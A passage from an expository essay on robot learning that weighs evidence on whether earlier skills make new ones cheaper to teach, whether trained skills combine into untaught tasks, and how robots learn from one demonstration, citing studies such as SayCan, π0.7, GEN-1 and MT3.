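Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of how fast the cost might be falling. Suppose the first skill takes 50 demonstrations, the cost falls as a power of the number of skills, and after 532 skills it has dropped to a quarter. (This ignores the data from other laboratories.) Then 532ᵇ = 4, so *b* is about 0.22, and

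*c*(*n*) = 50 / *n*⁰·²²

The thousandth skill would take about 11 demonstrations, and all 1,000 together about 13,900. For 2,000 skills the total would be about 23,900, compared with 25,000 for the discounted robot. A company would hardly notice such a gradual decline in its budget. The improving robot, whose data needs per skill fall with the square root of the number of skills, would need only one twenty-third of the original data by the 532nd skill, which is far beyond anything the team measured.

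The real curve may have a different shape. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds consistent gains from varied data and from pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but it finds no exponent that holds across studies.

### The pretrained network without fine-tuning

The institute pretrained one network on demonstrations of more than 500 tasks. Without further training, its overall success rate on simulated tasks from its training data was statistically indistinguishable from that of the single-task policies. In the real world, it did worse than those policies under normal conditions and on robot stations that were not in the data for the task.

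The TRI LBM Team thinks this is partly a language problem. A network trained on hundreds of tasks has to identify the right one from the instruction, and this network had only a small language component. Fine-tuning removes the difficulty because the network then has only one task to perform. The team reported promising early signs from prototypes with larger language models.

The pretraining code also mistakenly rescaled some recordings with a different dataset's settings. Engineers rescale the numbers in each dataset to a common range before training because one robot may record larger movements than another. The team found the error only after the evaluations and did not repeat them because of the cost. In a smaller simulated experiment on tasks seen in training, correcting the error made little difference under normal conditions but improved results when conditions differed from those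 in training. The error therefore probably made pretraining look slightly less useful than it is.

Barreiros, Beaulieu, Bhat and many co-authors published a version of the study in *Science Robotics* in 2026, with the same main conclusions. Training the same network twice on the same data can produce policies of different quality. The team acknowledges that its statistical analysis doesn't account for this, because training every policy several times would have been very expensive.

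### Learning from pictures and other robots

Experience other than earlier skills can also help. In the institute's follow-up study, Lin and colleagues trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts. They started from a vision-language model and taught it to control the robot. The baseline learned only from the institute's robot recordings, while the other policies also trained on other data, which the researchers call co-training. The study used about 4,000 hours of robot and human activity and 50 million pairs of images and text.

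Three kinds of training material improved performance under distribution shift and on unseen tasks: questions and answers about pictures, written descriptions of what the robot or a person was doing, and recordings from other robots. None of them made a significant difference on tasks from the training data. Converting the robot's movements into discrete codes, somewhat like words, brought no significant benefit either.

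The researchers combined everything that had worked and fine-tuned the resulting model on three new household tasks, with 200 demonstrations each. The tasks, which averaged 13 steps, were packing items into a string bag, pouring ingredients into soup and putting away clean dishes. The combined model completed 90.2% of the steps on average. Lin and colleagues report this as an improvement of 22.8% over the fine-tuned baseline and 42.9% over single-task policies. If these are relative improvements, the baseline scored about 73% and the single-task policies about 63%. The weaker policies mostly failed at precise movements, such as fitting a cap onto a bottle.

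Much of the gain over the baseline came from material that contained no robot actions. This complicates the case for counting skills, because a company could make the next skill easier to learn by adding captioned pictures to the training data, without teaching the robot any other skills. But the study used 200 demonstrations throughout and compared the results, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations the combined model would have saved.

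### One hour per task

In April 2026, Generalist AI announced GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5. The company pretrained it on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from low-cost devices worn by people doing everyday activities and jobs. None of this data came from robots. For each new task, the company then added about one hour of robot data, from which the model had to learn both the task and the robot's body.

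The company published success rates for three tasks, together with those of its previous model, GEN-0, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is clearer evidence that pretraining helps than the difference between GEN-0 and GEN-1, because the first two columns compare two versions of the same model. GEN-1 had more pretraining than GEN-0, but it also learned from its own practice by reinforcement learning, received guidance from people and used new techniques while running. These combined changes also make it hard to say why GEN-1 matched GEN-0 in some tests with a tenth of the task data.

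An hour is little data. GEN-0 took about 34 seconds to fold a box, so an hour holds roughly 100 demonstrations if each takes about that long. That is fewer than the 210 used to train the 2023 egg-beating policy, which succeeded about half the time. The company says not every task it tried reached a 99% success rate, and it expects the data needed per task to fall further. IoT Tech News reports that GEN-1.5 has since adapted to simple tasks with one to five minutes of data, though with lower success rates.

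At an hour per task, GEN-1 would still need 1,000 hours to learn 1,000 tasks. On its own, then, it looks like a robot whose pretraining greatly reduces the time needed for every task, but which doesn't learn later tasks faster than earlier ones. The evidence that learning speeds up is the trend from each model to the next. Chollet's measure of intelligence would also count the pretraining, which adds another 500 hours per task when spread over 1,000 tasks.

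### What carries over

Other laboratories have found reductions of similar size. *RoboCasa365* (2026) tested policies in simulated kitchens with 50, 150 and 500 demonstrations per task and found that pretraining cut the data needed to about a third. In *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a policy pretrained on recordings from handheld grippers learned an insertion task from 800 demonstrations and did better than a comparison policy trained on 3,200. Both policies began with a pretrained vision-language model, so the advantage came from experience with movement rather than a better understanding of images.

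But pretraining doesn't always help. *FlowScope* (2026) compared two kinds of pretraining for surgical robots. One taught the network how points in the scene move in three dimensions, and the other used kinematics, the robot's own motion. Each policy then trained on half of the demonstrations of picking up an object. The network pretrained on scene movement succeeded in 52% of 50 trials, as often as a network without pretraining that trained on all the demonstrations. The network pretrained on kinematics succeeded in 26%, no better than the 28% for a network without pretraining that trained on the same half.

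What a network carries over from earlier skills also affects whether new ones keep getting easier to learn. Part of the benefit may be familiarity with the robot's own arms and cameras. *MotionTrans* (2025) found that pretraining on the same robot doing different tasks helped more, on average, than pretraining on people doing the same tasks. But a network has to learn the robot's body only once, so this familiarity would make each later skill easier by the same amount, however many skills engineers add. Knowledge of how cloth folds or lids jam could keep growing with every new material, making later skills progressively easier. GEN-1's benefit from pretraining can't have come from familiarity with the robot, since its pretraining data contained no robots.

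More pretraining seems to keep helping, with diminishing returns. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compares five versions of a policy pretrained on 0 to 7,831 hours of video of people using their hands, with the same robot data, number of training steps and demonstrations of the new tasks. Success rates rose with every increase in video and had not levelled off at 7,831 hours. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), the model scored 0.28 out of 1 without pretraining, 0.47 with 100,000 pretraining demonstrations and 0.58 with a million. The last tenfold increase in data therefore closed about a fifth of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

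In that experiment, the researchers increased the amount of data without widening the range of tasks. A company that adds new kinds of tasks might do better.

### When there is plenty of data for the new task

The advantage of pretraining can disappear when the new task has enough demonstrations. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared four policies on one task with a low-cost robot arm. With 12 demonstrations, a fine-tuned π0.5 reached the target ball in 27 of 40 attempts, while ACT, a policy trained from scratch, did so in 6 of 60. But with 100 or more demonstrations, a policy with no pretraining was at least as successful as the fine-tuned model.

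In *MotionTrans*, the advantage faded even sooner. With 20 demonstrations of the new task, pretraining on robot data alone made very little difference, and pretraining on human data alone made none. Lin and colleagues similarly found that pretraining on movement codes extracted from video helped only when there was little robot data.

It is tempting to say that these results concern only the final performance and have nothing to do with how fast a robot learns. A runner who starts quickly is still a quick starter if others catch up. But the cost of a skill depends on the success rate we ask for, as these invented figures show:

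| Required success rate | Demonstrations from scratch | Demonstrations with pretraining | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 12 | 4 times |
| 80% | 75 | 50 | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | None |

If the two curves meet, the pretrained robot needs much less data to reach a 60% success rate, but just as much as the other robot to reach the 90% a factory might need. The saving in data would then be limited at the success rates that matter most to customers.

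It is unclear how often policies trained from scratch catch up with pretrained ones. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* covers a single task, and its advice to try training from scratch at 100 demonstrations is meant only as a starting point. On longer tasks, pretrained models were still ahead with 200 demonstrations in Lin and colleagues' study and with 229 in the breakfast test. In *HiFi-UMI*, the pretrained policy learned faster and ended up performing better.

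On the 16 seen tasks in simulation, the TRI LBM Team's fine-tuned and single-task policies often looked equally good until the lighting and textures changed. A policy trained from scratch on plenty of data may match a pretrained one in the lab but do worse in a customer's kitchen. A fair comparison of how much data the policies need therefore has to use the same test conditions as well as the same success rate.

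Better sensors and training methods can also make a skill easier to learn, without help from earlier skills. *FACTR 2* (2026) describes a way to estimate the forces on a cheap robot arm from its motor currents. The researchers taught two arms five delicate tasks, such as fitting belts around pulleys, with 250 demonstrations of each. They trained from scratch the part of the network that chooses actions, and showed it the moments just before contact more often because the robot tends to go wrong then.

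On the belt task, one type of policy completed 15% of the steps without force estimates, 43% with them, and 77% when it also had extra practice on the moments before contact. The demonstrations were the same in all three cases. The experiment did not include a fine-tuned foundation model, so it doesn't show whether policies trained from scratch catch up with one when data is plentiful. But it does show that a maker's record of how many demonstrations each skill took can be misleading. If the hundredth skill took a fifth as many demonstrations as the first, the reason might be that the robot had learned from the earlier skills, or that it had been fitted with touch sensors in the meantime. The maker could find out by training a network with no earlier skills on the hundredth task, using the new sensors, and counting the demonstrations it needs.

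## Whether trained skills combine into tasks never taught

A robot maker could eventually stop teaching new skills if its robot could combine old ones to do new tasks, even if earlier skills never made new ones easier to teach. A robot that can scoop, pour and push down a lever might make coffee in a French press without being shown how. Roboticists call this compositional generalisation. With it, the critics' premise that the list of wanted behaviours never ends would matter much less.

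Engineers have tried two designs for combining skills. In one, a planner, usually a language model, picks skills from a stored list and has the robot carry them out in order. In the other, a single network with no such list takes the instruction and, as the robot moves, blends whatever it has learned.

### Choosing from a list

SayCan, the Google system with 551 listed skills, is the best-known planner of this kind. Its language model doesn't write a plan freely. It scores every skill on the list, and Ahn and colleagues combine that score with a second one:

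score of a skill = p(useful next step | request and steps so far) × p(success | current situation)

The language model estimates the first probability, which is how likely the skill's description is to be the next line of a sensible answer. The second comes from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot is now. The program multiplies the two probabilities, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest result. The program then adds that skill's description to the text and scores all the skills again. The robot stops when "done" gets the highest score.

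Suppose someone asks for help with a spilled drink, and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Skill | Useful | Succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The robot goes looking for a sponge. Once it is in front of one, its chance of picking the sponge up rises to, say, 0.85, and it chooses that skill next. If the robot had used only the language model, it would have reached for a sponge that wasn't there, and it might just as well have picked up the apple if it had used only the value function.

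A language model can chain trained skills into tasks that nobody demonstrated as a whole, picking sensible sequences from millions of pointless ones. But each added skill lowers the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. If each skill works 90% of the time, a sequence of eight works 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. In SayCan's drawer test, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only a third of the requests.

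The planner can also only combine skills already on its list. No sequence of picking up, putting down and going to places will wipe a table. *Uni-Skill* (2026) lets the planner request a new skill when the stored ones fall short, so engineers don't have to guess in advance what the list should contain. But each new skill needs data, so a list that grows on demand can still be an ordinary skill library. Whether it is more than that depends on how much data each new skill requires.

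### New combinations that defeated robots in 2025

A single network isn't limited to a fixed list of skills, and it can adjust one movement to suit the next. For a long time these advantages were mostly theoretical.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*, built a simulated benchmark called AGNOSTOS to test it. The training set has 18 tasks with 200 demonstrations each, and the test has 23 other tasks. Thirteen of these share something with the training tasks, either a kind of object, such as cups, or a kind of movement, such as stacking. The other ten share neither. The split is a good one for our purposes, because a robot that recombines what it knows should have a chance at the thirteen, while the 18 training tasks offer it nothing to recombine for the ten. (A pretrained model may of course have picked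 up suitable parts elsewhere.)

The researchers ran 75 rollouts per task and tested three families of models: foundation models such as OpenVLA and π0, models pretrained on videos of people, and models designed for this simulator. They concluded that none generalised effectively to the unseen tasks.

Their own method, X-ICM, gives an ordinary language model old demonstrations written as text. For a new task, an image generator first predicts how the scene should look at the end, based on the opening picture and the instruction. The software compares the features behind this prediction with those of all 3,600 training demonstrations and keeps the 18 most similar. It writes each one as a line of text listing the name and grid position of every object, followed by the few important gripper positions as seven numbers each. The language model then continues the pattern for the new task.

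X-ICM improved on π0 by 6.0% and on VoxPoser, an earlier method built on pretrained models, by 7.9%. These gains are modest, but remarkable because the language model had no further training for the job. Finding the right old examples helped at least as much as π0's large collection of robot data.

Palleiko (2025) compared the two designs more directly in an MIT thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Skill-Based Imitation Learning Policies for Robotic Manipulation*. One policy compressed stretches of movement into "skills" and used them to plan, while the other didn't. The skill-based policy coped better with differently specified goals and with small disturbances. But neither policy had any meaningful success on new combinations of tasks without further training, so dividing behaviour into skills doesn't by itself make the skills combine. More variety in the training tasks brought the skill-based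 policy only limited gains.

### Training on videos of things that never happened

In *GR00T N1.5* (June 2025), NVIDIA reported better results for new verbs. Its foundation model for humanoid robots succeeded 38.3% of the time on 12 tasks, each with a verb for which nobody had recorded a teleoperated demonstration. The previous model, GR00T N1, succeeded 13.1% of the time and only repeated actions from pretraining, such as picking things up and placing them.

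However, the new model had trained on all 12 verbs. NVIDIA's *DreamGen* (2025) describes the process that produced the training data. Engineers fine-tune a video generator on recordings of the robot, then have it produce clips of the robot doing something new. Software estimates the movements that would have produced each clip, and the policy trains on the clips and movements as if they were real demonstrations. A humanoid learned 22 new behaviours this way, with teleoperated data from a single pick-and-place task in one environment.

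NVIDIA doesn't call the result fully zero-shot because, as it acknowledges, it trained the model explicitly on these tasks. The result is zero-shot only in that no operator ever steered the robot through them. The company leaves new verbs without such training to future work. N1.5 and N1 also differ in design. In a simple test with two pieces of fruit, N1.5 went for the one named in the instruction 93.3% of the time and N1 46.6%, so some of the gap on the new verbs may come from N1.5 following instructions more closely.

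Under this method, each new behaviour still needs its own dataset, which is consistent with the critics' first premise. But a computer makes the dataset, and if generating datasets became cheap and reliable enough, their number would hardly matter to a robot's owner. The combining happens mostly in the video generator, which has to predict how this robot would look doing something it has never done.

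### How π0.7 takes instructions

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, is the best-documented attempt to get a single network to combine skills. Much of the work went into the prompt, which is everything the network receives besides camera images and the robot's joint positions.

Earlier models from the company got a short description of the task. As Ai and colleagues explain, π0.7 can also get the current step (such as picking up the peeler when the task is to peel vegetables) and generated images of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. Further labels describe how the robot does the task, including the length of the attempt in time steps, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the robot is making a mistake, and whether the commands refer to the arm's joints or the gripper's position.

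During training, the labels describe what happened in each recording. The company needs them because it trains on clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts, rollouts of older models and videos of people, as well as good demonstrations. A network trained on all this without labels would learn some average of good and bad work. The labels let it learn how a clean attempt differs from a clumsy one, and after training the engineers always ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a brisk pace.

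To test this, the researchers sorted their laundry-folding data by quality and speed. They then trained two networks, one with the labels and one without, on each of the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the data. The networks trained with labels kept improving as worse data was added, while those trained without them could get worse.

Training also leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so that the network can work with whatever parts a user provides, such as words alone or words and a picture.

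### New tasks for π0.7

The robot did some short tasks straight away, although the company had collected no robot data for them. It pushed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a rice cooker, wiped a pair of headphones with a cloth and spun a desk fan.

Ai and colleagues write that the robot would fail if simply asked to do a longer task, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, because such tasks have many stages and can take five minutes. So a person coached it one step at a time, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". With this coaching, π0.7 could load and empty the air fryer, and toast a bagel in a toaster. The company's earlier models did very poorly with the same coaching because they didn't follow the instructions well enough.

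The researchers then trained a second policy on the coach's instructions, so that it generates the next instruction from the scene and the steps so far. On five new tasks that nobody had steered the robot's arms through, π0.7 performed about as well with this automatic coach as with the human one.

The result combines both designs by putting a planner on top of a blending network. Unlike SayCan's planner, this one can give instructions in ordinary words and isn't confined to a fixed list. The robot still needed a separate lesson for the air fryer, but the lesson consisted of telling it what to do, which an owner could do in a kitchen without teleoperation equipment.

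The most precise figures come from folding shirts. Physical Intelligence recorded most of its folding data on a small, light two-armed robot. It also trained π0.7 on other tasks with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table, but recorded no laundry folding with them. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 folded shirts successfully in 80% of attempts and completed 85.6% of the task on average.

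For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, controlled the same arms in the same task. None had folded a shirt with these arms before. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task. The network matched the operators' first attempts, but they would presumably have improved with practice, so it may not fold as well as an expert can.

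Ai and colleagues put π0.7's success rate at 60 to 80% for unseen tasks and for unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% for tasks in the training data. The gap is small enough to call the generalisation real, but it matters when a robot has to do several tasks in a row. If each task succeeds or fails independently, the robot would complete two unseen tasks 36 to 64% of the time, compared with 81% for two familiar tasks with a 90% success rate each.

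### Remixing or a larger library

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that pieces of an "unseen" task may well occur in their dataset, under another label or in passing. They had no robot recordings of the air fryer tasks, for instance, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in other laboratories' data. They grant that the model may mainly be "remixing" behaviours from other situations, which they call "the essence of compositional generalization". In their view, it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new arrangement of old parts, because either way the user can ask for the task instead of recording data for it.

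A critic can reply, as with pooled datasets, that the robot may just have learned so many skills that one of them closely matches nearly anything people ask for.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained one version of the model without the fifth of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. They then tested both on some of the new short tasks. The version without the varied fifth did significantly worse on every task, although both had the same amount of training data. This shows that variety helps with new tasks, beyond the effect of having more data. The experiment is better controlled than the RT-1 and Toyota Research Institute experiments, in which removing tasks also reduced the amount of data.

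But both sides can explain the result. Varied data would help a network that recombines parts by giving it more of them, and it would also help one that looks up near matches, because varied data is the most likely to contain them.

A hypothetical example shows how to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose researchers record 40 of the 200 possible pairs of ten movements and 20 objects, so that each movement occurs with four objects and each object with two movements. A robot that stores pairs can do those 40 and a few that closely resemble them. A robot that has learned movements and objects separately should also manage most of the other 160. If the researchers then record an eleventh movement with four objects, the first robot gains about four tasks and the second up to 20. Researchers could therefore train several networks on growing numbers of movements and count how many unrecorded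 pairs each can do. If that count grows only as fast as the number of recordings, the networks are storing pairs, but if it grows much faster, they are combining skills.

Withheld pairs are informative when copying the nearest recording would produce the wrong movement. A robot that can twist the lid off one jar will probably manage another jar by copying, so success with the second jar is little evidence that it can combine skills.

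The shirt experiment nearly meets this condition. When operators folded shirts with the small robot, they often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 lowered the gripper straight down onto the cloth, which suits those arms better. Copying the nearest shirt recording would have produced the tilted grasp. The network must have combined what it had learned about shirts with what it had learned about these arms, which a library of whole recordings can't do. It is also easier to confirm that a company never recorded a certain task on a certain robot than to confirm that its data contains no trace of the task.

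So for pairings of a known task with a known robot, "recombination" seems to me an accurate description and "larger library" does not.

It is still unclear whether trained skills combine into wholly new tasks, such as using an air fryer, because nobody has published a version of π0.7 trained without similar appliances.

The practical argument is also only partly right. An owner who requests only tasks covered by the training data won't notice whether the robot can combine its skills or only repeat the tasks it was taught. The maker will notice, because each new recording adds many tasks to a robot that combines skills but only one to a robot that doesn't.

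### Dream-1

In October 2026 Dream Labs, a start-up founded by former NVIDIA researchers, released a model called Dream-1. The company's *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) presents the model as able to run an unfamiliar robot on an untaught task in a new place, without fine-tuning. Customers connect a two-armed robot over the internet and pay from $3 an hour.

Dream-1 is a world action model, a network that predicts how the scene will look next and which movements will get it there. Video is meant to teach the network how objects behave, even if it contains no robot commands. The same researchers introduced a forerunner, DreamZero, in February. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) reports that 10 to 20 minutes of video of other robots or people, with no record of the commands, gave DreamZero a relative improvement of more than 42% on unseen tasks. After 30 minutes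 of unstructured "play" data from a new robot, DreamZero could control that robot and still attempt tasks it had no demonstrations of. Dream-1 is supposed to work on a new robot without this play data.

The company lists unseen tasks the model has done, including putting an egg into the empty place in a carton, pulling the cap off a highlighter and scooping in a litter box. Its videos of these successes show that the robot can do the tasks, but not how often it succeeds. Lü Qian's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (2026), gives an average score of 59% per task from the company's own evaluation. Lü warns that a benchmark score isn't a success rate in a real home or factory.

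Lü also describes the limits of Dream-1. It is mainly for robots with two arms and simple two-fingered grippers, so it doesn't cover walking, driving around, many-fingered hands or whole-body control. It specifies where the gripper should go but not the path of the entire arm, so it may fail if an obstacle is in the way, a joint reaches its limit, or the arm is built very differently from those it was trained on.

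When the model can't do a task on its own, customers can send in a few demonstrations and get a version fine-tuned for their task or robot. Dream Labs is thus betting that teaching skills one at a time will become the exception, though it doesn't expect to eliminate the practice yet.

### A general language model at the controls

The most surprising evidence comes from models not built specifically for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks ranged from playing a melody on a toy piano to loading a washing machine.

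For each task, a model had five practice episodes, each in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and details such as the melody, starting each from a fresh copy of its notes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

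The successes were spread very unevenly across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. All the models walked the robot to its goal every time. If all those walks counted as successes, these four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes on the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry was in the washing machine at the end.

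No one demonstrated any of these tasks to the models during the test, and the models' weights did not change. The models did need some experience of each task, but they got it by trying things out and taking notes rather than from 200 recorded demonstrations per task. Such practice is easy in simulation, but a real robot practising loading a dishwasher will break some plates.

Robot data may still be necessary. Vedder, who is one of π0.7's many authors, writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to be pretrained on both first-person recordings of people and teleoperated robot data. He credits this training for Astra's ability to control robots on basic tasks without further preparation. If he is right, Astra resembles π0.7 more than its name suggests, though a far larger share of its knowledge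 comes from text and pictures. Vedder also doubts that imitation will be enough. He thinks people can't go on correcting a robot on every new task until it is reliable, and expects robots will have to practise by reinforcement learning in simulations built from real scenes.

The results also hold on real robots, but with lower success rates. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which models control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before. The previous 143 attempts at the T-shirt task had all failed.

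General models now lead some comparisons with networks trained specially for robots. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard for simulated tasks, a system built around a language-model agent succeeded in 86.0% of 3,000 attempts, while the best system of any other type succeeded in 51.0%. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, ranks language models first and second in its November index. Across five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks on which the leading policy succeeds in at least 80% of attempts grew from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% within another three months.

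These models have also changed the case for giving a planner a list of skills. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a two-armed robot with and without such a list. When it chose from a set of ready-made movements with written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler of two tests. When it looked through the cameras and directed the movements itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test, at a cost of about $5 per attempt. SayCan's language model needed a list because it couldn't see the kitchen or move an arm. GPT-6 Astra could do both, and it did better without the list in Toropov's tests.

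## Learning a new task from one demonstration

Some tasks, such as tying a shoelace, are easy for most people to demonstrate but hard to put into words, so even a robot that follows instructions well may need to be shown them. If a robot could learn a new task from one demonstration, the critics could no longer argue that every new behaviour needs its own large dataset.

One university laboratory has tried to teach robots a new task from one demonstration by using an open library, which stores every demonstration and replays the closest match. Several companies have instead trained networks that take the demonstration as part of their input.

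### A library of 1,000 demonstrations

The library comes from Edward Johns's laboratory at Imperial College London, which published *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* in *Science Robotics* in November 2025. Its system, Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), stores each demonstration as a single picture with depth information and a list of gripper positions, instead of training a policy on the demonstrations.

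The researchers split every task into reaching the object and acting on it. A gripper holding a plug can approach the socket by many paths, because only its final position matters, but the insertion has to follow a precise path. The demonstrator therefore records only the second part, starting with the gripper already in place.

Suppose someone asks the robot to scoop an egg out of a pan. MT3 then does the following:

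1. It uses the words of the request to find all the stored demonstrations of scooping an egg from a pan.
2. It compares the shape and position of the pan in front of it with those in the recordings, and picks the closest match.
3. It estimates how the pan's position differs from the recorded one, and shifts the starting position of the gripper to match.
4. It replays the recorded motion of the gripper to the end, without using the camera to correct it.

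The third step is a short calculation:

*T*(now) = *T*(shift) · *T*(recorded)

Here *T*(recorded) is the position and orientation of the gripper at the start of the demonstration, and *T*(shift) is the movement and rotation that would line up the pan in the demonstration with the current one. If the current pan is further to the right and turned by 30 degrees, the gripper's starting position moves and turns with it, so the gripper starts in the same place relative to the pan.

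To teach the robot another task, the demonstrator adds one recording to the memory. No network needs further training.

### What MT3 could and couldn't do

In the first set of experiments, with 3,450 rollouts and 70 objects, the researchers compared MT3 with four alternatives. Three also split the task but used behaviour cloning for one or both parts. The fourth was a single network that learned the whole movement. MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than any of the others with 50. But the single network improved quickly between 10 and 50 demonstrations, while the split methods levelled off. The researchers expect the single network to overtake the split methods with enough data.

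They then taught the robot 1,000 tasks, with one demonstration each. This took 17 hours, or about a minute per task, and involved 402 objects. The robot attempted each task twice. It also made two attempts at each of 100 further tasks with objects it had no demonstrations for, for a total of 2,200 attempts. Between 5 and 20 other objects were also present, the lighting varied, and the target object could be turned by up to 45 degrees.

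MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of attempts at tasks it had been shown and 68% of attempts with new objects. For a new mug, it used the recording of the most similar mug and moved as if the two were identical. This often works because people grasp most mugs in much the same way.

Success rates were above 80% for wiping, stirring, placing and grasping, where a small error in position rarely matters. Inserting a plug or hanging up a key was harder, because the gripper has to be accurate to the millimetre and can't correct its path. Folding cloth requires adjusting to the material as it moves, which a replayed motion can't do. MT3 failed to swipe a card on a new cash register because it lined up the gripper with the register as a whole, and the slot was in a different place.

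An expert also looked for the cause of each failure on the 1,000 taught tasks. In 22.3% of failures, MT3 had picked an unsuitable demonstration. In 19.5% it hadn't separated the object properly from its surroundings, and in 23.9% it had estimated the object's position incorrectly. For example, it could fail to detect the small spout of a kettle and approach from the wrong side. Another 20.2% came from tasks in which the robot was already holding an object that sat differently in the gripper than it had during the demonstration.

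### Whether a cheap library is a general learner

MT3 contradicts the premise that each new behaviour needs many examples, at least for short tasks that tolerate small errors. But it is also a skill library, because each skill needs its own recorded demonstration.

MT3 would look like an excellent learner if we counted only demonstrations. The invented robot needs 50 demonstrations for its first skill and 50/√*n* for its *n*th. It keeps getting better at learning, but needs more than one demonstration per skill until its 2,500th. In total, it would use more demonstrations than MT3 until both had learned almost 10,000 skills. A robot maker that wanted 1,000 simple skills would do better to choose the library.

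MT3 benefits from earlier learning, because its engineers trained networks to compare shapes and estimate positions before anyone recorded the 1,000 tasks. That makes it a general learner in a modest sense. But the recordings don't improve those networks, so adding more demonstrations doesn't make MT3 better at learning. If a task needs a movement halfway between two recorded ones, MT3 has to choose one of the two.

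The controlled experiments show this limit. The researchers kept the total at 150 demonstrations and spread them over 10, 30 and 50 tasks, which added objects for each type of action. MT3 got better with new objects because it was more likely to find a close match, but it got worse at the tasks it had been shown because it sometimes picked a recording of a different object in a similar position.

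The single network improved on both. With 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks, it did about as well as it had with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. It started far behind MT3, but what it learned from one task helped with others. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks were different, but it suggests that how well a system learns from one demonstration doesn't show whether it is getting better at learning.

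### Three to twelve seconds of example

A network can also receive the demonstration as part of its input and do the task immediately, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The language model GPT-3 made it well known. According to figures that Generalist AI cites, GPT-3 answered about 45% of test questions correctly when given one example and about 65% when given roughly 100.

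The company's GEN-1.5, from August 2026, takes a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Someone usually records the demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers, so it contains movements as well as pictures. The model can hold 30 seconds of experience at a time, so a 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for what the robot itself has just seen and done. This is one reason to keep the tasks short.

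With one example, GEN-1.5 had an average success rate of 59% across ten tasks, which included handling zips, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The average rose to 83% when the company fine-tuned the model on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. This fine-tuning used only ten gradient steps (adjustments of the weights), whereas earlier robot models could take tens of thousands.

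GEN-1.5 can also take two examples as input together. Generalist AI recorded one of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it. The robot unzipped the pouch and then took out the money. In between, it moved its grippers into place and adjusted its hold, which neither recording showed. MT3 can't do this because it only replays its recordings. This result is evidence that GEN-1.5 can join skills, though the company published it as a video without a success rate.

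The behaviour that attracted most attention, scooping up a block with a dustpan, came after fine-tuning on five minutes of sweeping with a brush, not on a single example. When given a banana, the same model used it like a brush, but this required only a new grip for a familiar sweeping motion, so the dustpan is better evidence of generalisation. In another test, after a single gradient step, the robot removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl. The company found that such improvisation was more common with fewer fine-tuning steps, perhaps because the model then stayed closer to what it had learned in pretraining.

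### Reminding or teaching

Generalist AI describes this kind of adaptation as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Ten gradient steps changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which the company takes as a sign that the training slightly rearranges existing knowledge. Li Yuan (2026) similarly argues in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, a report for the Chinese outlet GeekPark, that an example lasting a few seconds can't teach a robot how to grasp and control objects from scratch, so it can only indicate what to do now.

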